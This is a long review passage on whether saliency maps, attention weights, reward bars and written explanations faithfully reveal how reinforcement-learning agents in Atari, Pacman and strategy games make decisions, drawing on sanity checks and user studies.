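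The displayed score was often as bright as the player, possibly because the agent used it to track its place on a memorised route (*Amidar* plays out the same way each time). The researchers altered the display in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, but the score's brightness changed over time in nearly the same way as in normal play. For the object-removal maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was at most 0.27. The map therefore correctly marked the score as important, but the score's brightness was a poor guide to how much a particular change would hurt performance.

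In *Breakout*, researchers had often interpreted high saliency around a gap in the bricks as a sign that the agent was aiming at the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested this by sliding the wall sideways. The saliency weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle along with the wall did not restore the original pattern. An agent that had learned to aim at tunnels in general should respond to a tunnel wherever it is.

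The maps could still be faithful despite these results. The *Breakout* agent may have depended on bricks in one part of the wall and learned nothing about tunnels in general, in which case a map that changes when the tunnel moves is accurate. The mistake was to conclude that the agent was aiming at the tunnel just because the highlighted pixels mattered.

In Pacman, it is similarly easy to mistake a bright ghost for evidence that the agent is tracking the ghost. The brightness means that altering the ghost changes the network's output. Tracking also requires the agent to respond to the ghost's position as it moves around the maze. An agent that had memorised a route, and used the ghost's position only to tell how far along the route it was, could produce the same bright ghost.

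Huber, Limmer and André point out that when a claim of this kind fails, it is unclear whether the map was faulty or people misread it. Finding out which happened requires tests that do not depend on anyone's interpretation.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests for image classifiers. In one, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input. A map that reflects what the network learned should change in the process.

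The other test used a network trained on pictures with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. The network reached more than 95% accuracy on those pictures but could only guess on new ones. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map of a CT scan looked the same whether the network was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

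Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Methods that multiply the gradient by the picture had mixed results. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the map still showed the outline of a bird, but positive and negative contributions were scrambled. With signs included, the correlation with the original map was close to zero, but a person comparing the two by eye could easily have missed the change. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts a similar result from the label test, in which many methods gave sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that could only guess.

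The outlines in the maps come largely from the picture itself. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network, produced images very similar to some of the maps. Even random convolutional filters respond differently at an edge than in a flat area, so a map can trace an object's edges regardless of what the network has learned. People tend to accept such a map because the outlined object is usually the one they expected to matter.

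Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies it to a new image classifier. But passing is only a minimum requirement, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. A map that passes depends on the weights, but it may not show their effect correctly. A procedure that used the weights to generate a meaningless pattern would also pass.

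### A benchmark on Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André applied the weight test to the five methods in their benchmark. Their agents played Pacman, *Breakout*, *Space Invaders* and *Frostbite*, and they used 1,000 situations from each game. Most of the maps changed considerably as more layers became random.

The main exception was Greydanus and colleagues' blur map. It changed little when only the output layer was random, although that layer converts everything the network has detected into Q-values. The researchers tried covering patches with black instead of blurring them, but this made little difference. Scoring each patch only by its effect on the chosen action, instead of on all the actions, made the map depend much more on the weights. Counting changes to every action is also why the lives counter scored so highly in the *Breakout* example.

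They also tested whether the pixels that a map ranks highest have the largest effect. They began with a completely covered frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, starting with the highest-ranked. After each step they recorded the network's output. If the ranking is good, the output should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. They did this for the Q-value of the chosen action and for its advantage, which is how far that Q-value exceeds the average over all $n$ actions:

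$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q(s,a_i)$$

Raising every Q-value by the same amount doesn't change the advantage, so changes in the advantage can be used to test whether a map highlights what affects the agent's choice of action.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers covered the frame. These are the average areas for Pacman, where higher is better within each column:

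| Map | Q-value, black cover | Advantage, black cover | Q-value, noise cover | Advantage, noise cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Grey squares | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurred circles | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Blur map | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

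Maps made with black squares did very well when the test also used black, but worse than a random map when it used noise. Maps made with grey squares had the opposite result. The original blur map always scored close to the random one. Scores also varied a lot, and the average of 3.08 for black squares has a standard deviation of 3.2.

Huber, Limmer and André tried 4,918 combinations of settings and found no method that did well on every version of the test. They conclude that none of the methods shows the most relevant part of the frame in general. Each shows something narrower. SARFA with black circles shows which objects' presence affected the choice of action, because Pacman's background is black and covering an object with black is much like deleting it. Black squares are better for showing which objects affected the agent's estimate of how well it was doing. A caption such as "what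 the agent is looking at" does not distinguish between these two uses.

A low score on this test may mean that the map is poor or that the network responds erratically to unfamiliar frames. A half-covered frame is unlike anything in the game, and the agents sometimes gave a fully covered frame a higher value than the original.

### The dispute over attention weights

An attention map shows numbers that the network uses, but this alone may not make the map faithful. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if the weights explain a decision, they should also agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output. They tested this mainly on models that read a text in both directions and then give each word an attention weight. One task was classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

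Jain and Wallace found that attention weights and gradients often ranked the words differently. The rank correlation between them, which would be 1 if the orders matched, was about 0.37 for film reviews and ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across all the tasks. Shuffling the weights among the words often had little effect on the output. Jain and Wallace also searched for the most different weights that would give nearly the same answer. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while the alternative weights highlighted "was".

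They suggest this happens because the model has already mixed information from different words before it computes the weights, so the position of "was" may also carry information about "waste". In simpler models that process each word separately, the correlations with gradients were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (*Attention is not not Explanation*, 2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but objected to their altered attention weights. A trained model computes its own weights, and its other parts are trained to work with them. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A decision may also have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second does not make the first false.

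Their own experiments gave some support to both sides. They first made all the attention weights equal. On a news-sorting task, this lowered accuracy (as an F1 score, where 1 is perfect) only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention hardly mattered there, so they could not use the task to test whether it explained anything.

For the remaining tasks, they trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while using different weights. This worked, but for most tasks, making the weights differ as much as Jain and Wallace's had would change the predictions. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler model that saw every word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the copying model's weights. So the original weights contained useful information about which words mattered.

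The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the alternative weights should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account of a decision. They differ from the other side on how much an explanation has to do. Very different weights could produce the same robot movement, which is a serious problem if viewers will take an overlay as showing what caused the movement, but a smaller one if the overlay is only meant to suggest which objects are worth testing. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports a later view that the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. A study with people, *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), reached the firmer conclusion stated in its title.

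These experiments used language models, mostly of a type older than the transformers that control many robots. But transformers also mix information between positions, as the OpenVLA robot model did when image information reached its actions through the written prompt. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions that Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when other saliency measures exist. For video, one reason is that attention maps take so little compute. Developers can use them to pick out a candidate object, then mask it to see whether the robot's movement changes.

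### Following the maps through training

Beylier and colleagues followed each object's share of LRP relevance throughout training, whereas developers often look at a few frames from a finished agent and can easily find one that supports a preferred explanation. The researchers call this share "attention", although it does not come from attention layers. They used the same frames each time, so any change in the totals had to come from the network's weights and not from the edges or colours in the pictures. This precaution matters because, according to Huber, Limmer and André, tests by Sixt and colleagues showed that some methods in the LRP family depend little on the learned weights.

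In *Breakout*, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms. Early in training, before their results had noticeably improved, all the agents shifted relevance from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle. By the end, the bricks had about 60% of the relevance in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn from a stored collection of past play, but only about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, which do not.

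If those figures reflect what the agents use, changing the colour of the bricks should harm mainly the DQN and QR-DQN agents. With recoloured bricks, those agents lost almost all their reward, while the others played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks affected none of the agents. The stored play seems to be part of the reason for the reliance on bricks. With larger stores, the bricks' share of relevance rose from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller stores coped better with recoloured bricks.

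In a version of *Pong* with a second ball that earned no reward, the maps still assigned that ball some relevance. The researchers then set up 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. Agents usually went for the ball with more relevance, but they sometimes chased the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the overall pattern.

The evidence from a simulated human arm is weaker. When the arm had to press coloured buttons, the agent relied more on information about its own joints and muscles than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were. Consistent with this, agents trained with buttons that moved around gave the buttons more relevance. But those were different agents trained on a harder task. Moving the buttons for the original agent would have been a more direct test.

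The *Breakout* result is good evidence that maps can contain accurate information about an agent, because they correctly predicted which agents would fail. But the prediction came from averages over many frames, not from someone watching an overlay. The method also needs people to decide in advance what counts as an object, and it can miss relations between objects. It could show that a ghost matters to a Pacman agent, but not whether the agent uses the ghost's distance, speed or colour.

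### Maps that look right

In Beylier and colleagues' *Pong* games, LRP put more of the relevance on objects than the three other methods they tried, which put more than 60% on the background. This makes LRP convenient for comparing objects, but it doesn't show that LRP is more accurate. If the network really does respond to the background, a map that assigns it little relevance is misleading. The main *Breakout* and *Pong* findings also held with the other methods, and the behaviour tests supported them, so they deserve more trust than findings that rest on a tidy map alone.

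Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish between faithful explanations, which reflect how a model reaches its output, and plausible ones, which make sense to a person. A study that asks viewers whether a map "looks reasonable" measures only plausibility. Suppose an *Amidar* agent relies heavily on the score display, and viewers have to choose between two maps. One highlights the score. The other comes from an edge detector and outlines the player and the nearby enemies. Many people would probably choose the edge detector's map because a good player watches the enemies, even though that map contains no information about the agent. Such ratings are most misleading when an agent is faulty, since a faithful map of it may look wrong.

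Puri and colleagues checked their chess maps against the pieces that human experts considered important. Huber, Limmer and André point out that this measures agreement with human reasoning, not with the program's. A program can choose the same move as an expert for a different reason. Agreement with experts is still useful if the map is supposed to teach someone chess.

Researchers often adjust a saliency method's settings until its maps look reasonable. Huber, Limmer and André warn that such maps may be convincing without matching what the agent uses. They add that user studies on their own may measure only how convincing a map looks. That risk is greatest when participants just give their opinion of the map. It is smaller when they have to predict the agent's next move, because a convincing but false map should lead them to wrong predictions.

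## Experiments on predicting and describing an agent's behaviour

Iyer and colleagues found that people predicted Pacman's next move about as well with saliency maps as with plain screenshots. In a larger experiment, Anderson and colleagues asked people both to predict an agent's behaviour and to describe how it worked. Saliency maps did not improve predictions overall. They may have improved the descriptions a little, and reward bars improved them more.

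### Maps in place of screenshots

Iyer and colleagues recruited 40 people at the University of Pittsburgh and first tested whether they could connect saliency maps to a game. Participants watched a five-second clip of Pacman twice, then saw three frames of object saliency maps and said whether the maps came from that clip. In half of the 20 trials, the maps came from a different clip, in which Pacman was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so people couldn't answer just by checking where he was. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first ten trials to 65.5% in the last ten, so they were still learning to read the maps when the task ended.

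In the prediction test, each clip stopped just before Pacman had to choose a direction. Half of the participants then saw the last three frames as screenshots, and the other half saw saliency maps of the same frames. The screenshot group predicted 56.5% of the moves correctly and the saliency group 58%, a difference of three correct predictions out of 200, with 20 people per group and ten moves each. Given how much individual scores varied, the true effect of the maps could be anywhere from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 9, so the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

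The two groups had similar averages but differed widely on some trials. The screenshot group did better on one of the ten moves and the saliency group on two others, including the junction where Pacman ignored the cherry. At that junction, all but one of the people in the screenshot group who expected Pacman to go left mentioned the cherry in their explanations. None of the three differences would remain significant after a strict correction for making ten comparisons, but overall, which display worked better varied significantly from trial to trial (p = 0.005). This fits the idea that a map is most useful when the game situation would lead people to the wrong answer.

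The saliency group saw maps instead of screenshots, so the experiment did not test maps overlaid on the game. The maps had no walls and showed objects only as shaded shapes. Since this group did as well as the group that saw screenshots, the maps must have contained something useful, although both groups had also just watched the clip. A viewer who saw the map on top of the game might do better than either group. Iyer and colleagues also suspect that more training would have helped, since participants had only two practice trials.

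The last of the three maps showed the moment of the decision people had to predict. They could predict it correctly by reading that map well, without learning anything about the agent that would help them predict its next one.

### A strategy game with four displays

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives the full results of the experiment with the purpose-built strategy game. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quarters. Each quarter can hold a fort, a town, a city or an enemy tank, and the agent must attack one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points if it or its friends take damage. When it destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. A big fort is worth more points than a small one, but attacking it leaves the agent weaker for the next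 map.

The 124 participants had no training in AI. They came to the laboratory in 55 sessions of up to six people, and the researchers randomly assigned each session to one of four displays:

- *No explanation.* The 31 people in this group, the control group, saw only the game, the agent's moves and the score.
- *Saliency maps.* Another 31 people also saw one row of five maps for the action the agent had taken, one for each way of altering the objects.
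- *Reward bars.* For each of the four possible attacks, 32 people saw six bars, one for each type of predicted reward. The six bars add up to the attack's Q-value.
- *Both.* The last 30 people saw the reward bars and four rows of saliency maps.

The reward bars showed gains and losses, and they let people compare the chosen attack with the three the agent had rejected. The saliency maps did not show whether changing an object raised or lowered the agent's estimate.

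Each session began with a 20-minute tutorial, in which the researchers compared the saliency maps to the agent's eyeballs. Participants then worked through 14 decision points. At each one, they looked at the game map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They then saw what the agent did and the explanation for it. Unlike Iyer's participants, they did not see a saliency map of a decision before predicting it. The saliency maps could help only by improving their mental model of the agent, which they then had to apply to new situations.

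### What people wrote about the agent

After the last decision, participants described the agent's method in their own words, and the researchers scored the answers against their key. The group with both displays scored significantly higher than the control group, which saw no explanation (p = 0.005). The published variances imply a difference of about 23 points, on a scale where the four basic ideas together earn 100. The groups with only one display did not score significantly higher than the control group.

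Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups to separate the effects of the two displays. The 62 people who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than the 62 who had not (p = 0.012). The 61 who had seen saliency maps scored somewhat higher than the other 63, but a difference at least that large would occur about one time in 12 even if the maps had no effect (p = 0.086).

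The scoring key probably favoured people who saw the reward bars. One of the four basic ideas it gave credit for was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the tutorial had described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars. The idea was worth 25 points, so this difference alone would raise the average score of those who saw the bars by about 10 points relative to the rest. The idea is correct, but these people may have learned it from the label on the chart rather than from the bars themselves.

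The researchers also looked at which participants had noticed subtler things.

| What participants noticed | Number who noticed | Which display they had seen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts with future rewards in mind | 13 | 9 had seen reward bars |
| It expects penalties for harming friends when it should not | 8 | 8 had seen reward bars |
| It behaves differently when it is close to death | 15 | 10 had seen saliency maps |

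The unfounded expectation of penalties, which the researchers called "paranoia", was a real flaw in the agent. During training, the agent explored by sometimes attacking at random, and some of these attacks hit its friends. Its learning method, SARSA, estimates future rewards as if exploration will continue. The random attacks stopped when training ended, but the estimates still included the penalties for them. The trained agent seemed never to attack a friend if it had any alternative, yet it often predicted heavy losses from harm to friends even when it was about to attack an enemy.

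This flaw was visible in the bar chart, where an attack on an enemy fort had a long negative bar for damage to friends. A saliency map could show at most that an estimate depended on which objects were friends. All eight people who noticed the flaw had seen the bars. About half of all participants had seen them, so the chance of this happening would be less than 1% if the bars made no difference. Still, 54 of the 62 people who saw the bars did not mention the flaw.

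The evidence that saliency maps helped people notice the agent's recklessness is weaker. When its health was low, the agent tended to go on what the researchers called "suicide" missions, attacking wherever it could do the most damage. The saliency maps included one for health, which may have drawn people's attention to this. But even if the maps made no difference, there would be about a one in seven chance that at least ten of the 15 people who noticed the behaviour had seen them. The researchers also picked these observations from a list of 18 kinds of statement because they differed between the groups in interesting ways.

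### What people predicted

The four groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the agent's moves. Accuracy depended much more on the situation. At four of the 14 decision points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation, though one of these was trivial because the map had only one enemy. At two other decision points, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

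Reward bars seemed to help people predict the agent's move when the map included an enemy tank. The agent ignored these tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, but many people expected it to rescue a friendly city that a tank was attacking. At one such decision, only 19 of the 124 participants predicted correctly, and 13 of those had seen reward bars. The two groups with reward bars were the most accurate at all three decisions involving enemy tanks. None of the six reward types covered damage to a tank, so people who saw the bars had a reason to expect the agent to leave tanks alone. People who saw only saliency maps often still assumed the agent would defend its friends.

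As with the cherry in Pacman, an explanation was most useful where common sense about the game was wrong. Here, though, the useful information was the value of each outcome, which these saliency maps did not show.

The saliency group was the most accurate at five of the 14 decision points. With four groups, each would be the most accurate at three or four decision points by chance alone. No group showed any sign of improving during the session. The decisions varied in difficulty, which could hide some learning, but people who were building a better mental model from each explanation should eventually have become more accurate than those who saw none.

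People's reasons for their predictions suggest they made little use of the saliency maps. Over the 14 decisions, the control group cited the current state of the game, such as a fort's health, 11.6 times on average, and the saliency group 11.2 times. Some people predicted the agent's move by imagining its next explanation, for example which attack would have the tallest bar. People with only reward bars did this 3.5 times on average, compared with once for people with only saliency maps. People with both displays did it 3.3 times, and 91% of the explanations they imagined involved only the bars.

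The maps may have influenced participants more than these counts show. A participant who wrote that a fort was small and had low health might have learned from the size and health maps that these features mattered, but the researchers would have counted the comment as an observation about the game.

### The cost of seeing both displays

At three decision points (the sixth, ninth and eleventh), the group with both displays predicted worst and the control group predicted best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to too much information. They picked out these three decisions after seeing the results, so confirming the pattern would take a new experiment.

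Measurements of time and effort also suggest that people with both displays had too much to take in. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. The group with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. The researchers also estimated how long this group should have taken by adding up the extra time people needed when they saw each display alone. The group took longer than this estimate at every decision point.

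At the end of the session, participants rated how demanding the task was on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Among those who saw an explanation, people with reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than people with only saliency maps (p = 0.007). The group with both displays also felt more pressed for time than expected from the other groups' ratings. One participant complained that working out the main reason for the agent's moves was "confusing all around".

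The design makes it hard to tell what caused the better descriptions or the extra burden. People with both displays saw four rows of saliency maps, while those with only saliency maps saw one. The group with both displays might have given better descriptions because they combined two kinds of explanation, or because they saw more maps. The extra maps alone might also explain their poor predictions at three decision points. The researchers did not track where people looked, so it is unclear how many maps anyone used. Showing both groups the same maps would make the comparison cleaner.

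The low mental demand of the saliency maps is also hard to interpret. People may have found the maps easy to understand, or they may have just glanced at them and gone back to the game. The reasons they gave for their predictions fit the second explanation better.

### Partial credit for near misses

Scoring predictions as simply right or wrong could hide a benefit of the maps. Suppose that a map leads people to stop predicting the agent's worst option and start predicting its second best. They now understand the agent better, but their score is still zero. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, therefore use the agent's own estimates to give partial credit. If the agent chooses action $\hat a$ and participant $i$ predicts $a_i$, the losses in value and in rank are

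$$LV = V(\hat a) - V(a_i), \qquad LR = R(a_i) - R(\hat a)$$

where $V$ is the agent's estimate for an action, such as its Q-value, and $R$ is the action's place in the agent's ranking, with 1 for the best. The first decision in the strategy game gives these scores:

| Predicted attack | Q-value | Simple score | Loss in value | Loss in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's choice | 31 | Right | 0 | 0 |
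| Its second choice | −28 | Wrong | 59 | 1 |
| Its third choice | −284 | Wrong | 315 | 2 |
| Its last choice | −313 | Wrong | 344 | 3 |

Loss in value shows that the second choice was much closer to correct than the other two. Loss in rank treats every step down the list as equal, which discards information but makes sense when the agent's estimates have no meaningful unit. Both measures require the agent's estimates for the actions it did not take.

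When Koujalgi and colleagues rescored the predictions of Anderson's 124 participants, they still found no significant differences between the groups (p = 0.59 for loss in rank and 0.87 for loss in value). They also built a statistical model to predict people's losses from the display they had seen and the objects on the map. The procedure for dropping weak predictors removed the display first.

Their third measure compares the agent's ranking with a ranking made from a whole group's predictions, where the action with the most votes comes first. They adapted it from rank-biased overlap, a measure of how similar two ranked lists are, and call it mRBO. Suppose that the agent has $k$ possible actions and that $m$ of them received votes. If $o_d$ is the number of actions that are in the top $d$ of both rankings, then

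$$\text{mRBO} = p^k\,\frac{o_k}{m} + (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{d-1}\,\frac{o_d}{\min(m,d)}$$

where $p$ is a number below 1 that gives the top of the list more weight. A perfect match scores 1. The measure is lenient, though. With $p = 0.9$, which is consistent with the published scores, a group that voted unanimously for the agent's second choice would get 0.9. On Anderson's data, the group with both displays had the best or equal best score at ten of the 14 decision points, compared with eight each for the control and saliency groups and seven for the reward-bar group. Many of these were ties.

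Koujalgi and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 86 people who did not study computer science. The participants predicted an agent's moves in a version of noughts and crosses with 36 squares, in which a player needs four in a row to win. Eight groups saw different combinations of three charts of the agent's scores, or no charts. None of the charts was a saliency map.

Simple scoring can be crude. At the second of the game's four predictions, only three of the 86 people were right, but 61.6% picked the same square, which the agent ranked among its best four. At the fourth prediction, 80 people were right. When nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds, the groups' scores can't differ much. There were no significant differences between the groups under simple scoring. Under loss in rank there was one, at the first prediction, where one group that had seen two charts chose worse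 squares than the others (p = 0.042). With several tests, a single result at that level could easily be due to chance.

Partial credit therefore makes sense in principle but has changed little so far. Harsh scoring alone does not explain why saliency maps failed to improve predictions in Anderson's experiment.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) dealt with a different problem, that a lucky guess counts as much as real understanding. Participants predicted the moves of an agent in the strategy game *StarCraft II* and got two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer. Under this rule, an answer is worth giving only if the person thinks it is at least 50% likely to be right, so a saliency map that made people confident without making them accurate would lower their scores.

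### Written explanations

Some explanations do help people predict an agent's moves. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested written explanations on 29 people. The agents were a medic and an engineer searching a grid of rooms after a disaster. The engineer might clear rubble as soon as it found any, or explore every room first. Participants did not know which strategy an agent was following. They watched it act, predicted its next move, read an explanation, and predicted the move again.

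To write the explanations, Zhang and colleagues trained a decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the agent. For each situation, they took the questions that led to the agent's action, such as whether a certain room was unexplored, and had a language model turn them into a short text. If these questions were only about unexplored rooms while there was rubble in view, the language model could infer that the agent was exploring.

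People predicted the next move significantly better with these texts than without any explanation. Their odds of answering correctly were about four times as high, which would raise someone from 50% correct to 80%. The texts also worked about as well as explanations by a human expert.

Part of this gain could come from having a second try at the same question, but people also had a second try after reading two other kinds of text, which were much less helpful. One was a plain rendering of the tree's questions, and the other came from a language model that had seen examples of the agent's behaviour instead of the tree. The odds of a correct answer were 18 times as high with the main texts as with the first of these, and 14 times as high as with the second. The figures suggest that the less helpful texts left people worse off than no explanation.

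The content of the text therefore mattered more than its being in words. Zhang and colleagues separately tested situations in which an exploring engineer and a rubble-clearing one would make the same move now but different moves next. Without the tree, the language model described the engineer as clearing rubble and never correctly identified an exploring one's strategy. With the tree, it was right 90% of the time. The model's mistake resembles that of the people who expected Pacman to go for the cherry, since both predicted that the agent would do what seemed sensible.

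Participants failed to detect false statements in the written explanations, just as people fail to notice when saliency maps are wrong. They also liked the explanations from the model that had not seen the tree about as much as the better ones, even though the former were much less useful for predicting the agent's behaviour. Some said in interviews that an explanation could still be valid for some other agent.

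This experiment had no saliency condition, so it cannot show that words are better than maps. The method also needs a structured list of facts about the situation, such as which rooms the agent has explored, and cannot yet work from images such as Atari frames. Words are not always the most helpful format, either. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), people predicted an agent's decisions better from a decision tree diagram than from either of two kinds of text, although they preferred the text.

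The successful explanations all connect the situation to the action. A path through a decision tree shows which facts lead to which move, and a reward bar shows what the agent expects to gain from that move. A saliency map highlights the important objects, but the viewer has to work out how they lead to the action.

### Naming the agent's goal

Most newer studies of saliency maps have not tested whether people can predict an agent's actions. Zuo and colleagues, who developed VisionMask, asked people yes-or-no questions about whether its maps matched their understanding and seemed reasonable. These questions test only whether the maps are plausible.

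Gyevnar and Towers point out that predicting an agent's next action may reveal little about its strategy, since the agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal. Action prediction also can't be used to test explanations that mention the next action, because they would give away the answer. Gyevnar and Towers suggest also asking people about the agent's overall goal, its smaller goals along the way, or what would have to change in the situation for it to act differently.

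Towers and colleagues tried the first of these with 100 people recruited online. Participants saw a scene from *Ms. Pacman* with an explanation of one of the four agents and had to identify that agent's goal. Each participant answered four questions for each of the four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
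| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |

With the saliency map, five of the 100 participants got at least three of the four questions right. Guessing, which would get 25% of answers right, would produce the same result, so people learned nothing useful from the map. With the video, 44 participants got at least three right. Participants did little better with the sentence naming the next action than with the map, which again shows that putting an explanation into words is not enough. They did best with the two explanations that showed something about the future.

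The chart of expected rewards was most useful for the agent that was trying to lose a life, where 50.5% of answers were correct. This was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the sign alone. With the chart, they did little better than guessing on the other three goals. As with the reward bars in the strategy game, people could use what the chart plainly showed but struggled to work out what the numbers meant.

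Accuracy with the saliency map was close to chance, but the errors had a pattern. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. People tended to think that the agent eating dots was after power pills and ghosts, and that the agent after power pills and ghosts was trying to survive. In 37 of 100 answers about the agent trying to lose a life, people said it was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people choose the goal for which they themselves would need the highlighted objects, but that the network may need different objects for that goal.

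The comparison put saliency maps at a disadvantage. Each map covered a single moment, and SARFA is meant to explain the choice of one action, whereas the video showed what the agent went on to do. People who watched several minutes of play with saliency maps overlaid could check many maps against the agent's behaviour. Because the video was so informative by itself, such an experiment would need a group that watches the same play without the overlay.

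## Experiments on judging and comparing agents from video

Greydanus and colleagues showed people the same play by two *Breakout* agents with and without saliency maps. They had trained one of the agents to rely on a spurious cue. About a third of viewers picked the sound agent after watching plain video, and more than half did after seeing the maps. Huber and colleagues later ran a larger and better controlled experiment with three Pacman agents and found no significant benefit from the maps.

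### An agent that read the answers off the screen

Greydanus and colleagues started with an expert *Breakout* agent. They added a few "hint pixels" at the top of every frame to show the expert's most likely action, then trained a new agent to imitate the expert. The new agent could do this by reading the hints, without learning anything about the ball. They trained a control agent the same way but gave its hint pixels random values, so it had to learn from the game itself.

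The flawed agent's play looked normal because both agents had learned to copy the same expert. An agent that reads the expert's move from the hints puts the paddle in the same place as one that follows the ball. By the end of training, both agents scored at least as well as a human baseline, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The flaw would affect play only if the hints disappeared or became wrong. But the saliency maps differed clearly between the two kinds of agent in all three games the researchers tried. The researchers knew what the maps should show because they had planted the hints themselves. For most of the claims collected in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, researchers did not have that knowledge.

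The researchers then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched a video of each *Breakout* agent and answered multiple-choice questions, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | After plain video | After video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
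| Agent that used the hints | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

Students also said what they thought each agent mainly used to make its decisions. After the plain video, 21 students thought the flawed agent used the ball, while after the maps, 21 said it used the hint pixels. Some still chose the ball, because the map highlighted both in some frames. At least three of the students who named the hint pixels did not then choose the control agent as more robust, so noticing the cue did not always lead to the right judgement.

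### How much of the change came from the maps

Everyone saw the plain video first. By the time the students answered again, they had watched each agent twice, and being asked the same question a second time may have made them doubt their first answer. No group watched the plain video twice, so we can't tell how much this mattered.

Greydanus and colleagues also report no significance test, and the totals are not enough to calculate one because the result depends on how many students switched in each direction. If seven switched to the control agent and nobody switched away from it, a change that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in 64. If nine switched to it and two switched away, it would happen about one time in 15. Even with the maps, only 18 of the 26 students who picked an agent were right, and guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 13.

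The evidence that the maps drew attention to the cue is stronger. After the plain video, 21 students named the ball, so at most ten can have named the hint pixels. After students saw the maps, 21 named the hint pixels. A second viewing is unlikely to explain that increase.

But the cue was unusually easy to expose because it appeared at the top of the frame, away from the ball and paddle, where a bright patch looks wrong even to someone who knows little about *Breakout*. If the cue had been a change in the colour of the ball, the maps of both agents would have highlighted the ball. The survey therefore supports the narrow claim that a map can reveal reliance on something plainly irrelevant to the decision. Greydanus and colleagues also used maps to work out why some weak agents played badly, but they did not test whether viewers could do the same.

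### Three Pacman agents and four kinds of video

Huber and colleagues showed people agents with different goals instead of one with a planted fault. They trained a regular agent on the game's points, a power-pill agent that earned rewards only for eating power pills, and a fear-ghosts agent that earned the usual points but lost a large amount whenever a ghost caught it. All three strategies make some sense in Pacman.

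The researchers recruited 134 people online (they reported 133 in a shorter 2022 account) and split them into four groups of 33 or 34. Each group saw a different kind of video: random clips, random clips with saliency maps, important clips, or important clips with saliency maps. The two groups with random clips saw mostly routine play, because common situations were the most likely to be picked. The researchers made ten sets of random clips so that the results wouldn't depend on one lucky or unlucky selection. They also hid the score and smoothed the maps from frame to frame to reduce flicker.

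This design fixes the main problem with the student survey. Nobody answered the same question both before and after seeing a map, and each group that saw maps had a matching group that saw the same kind of clips without maps.

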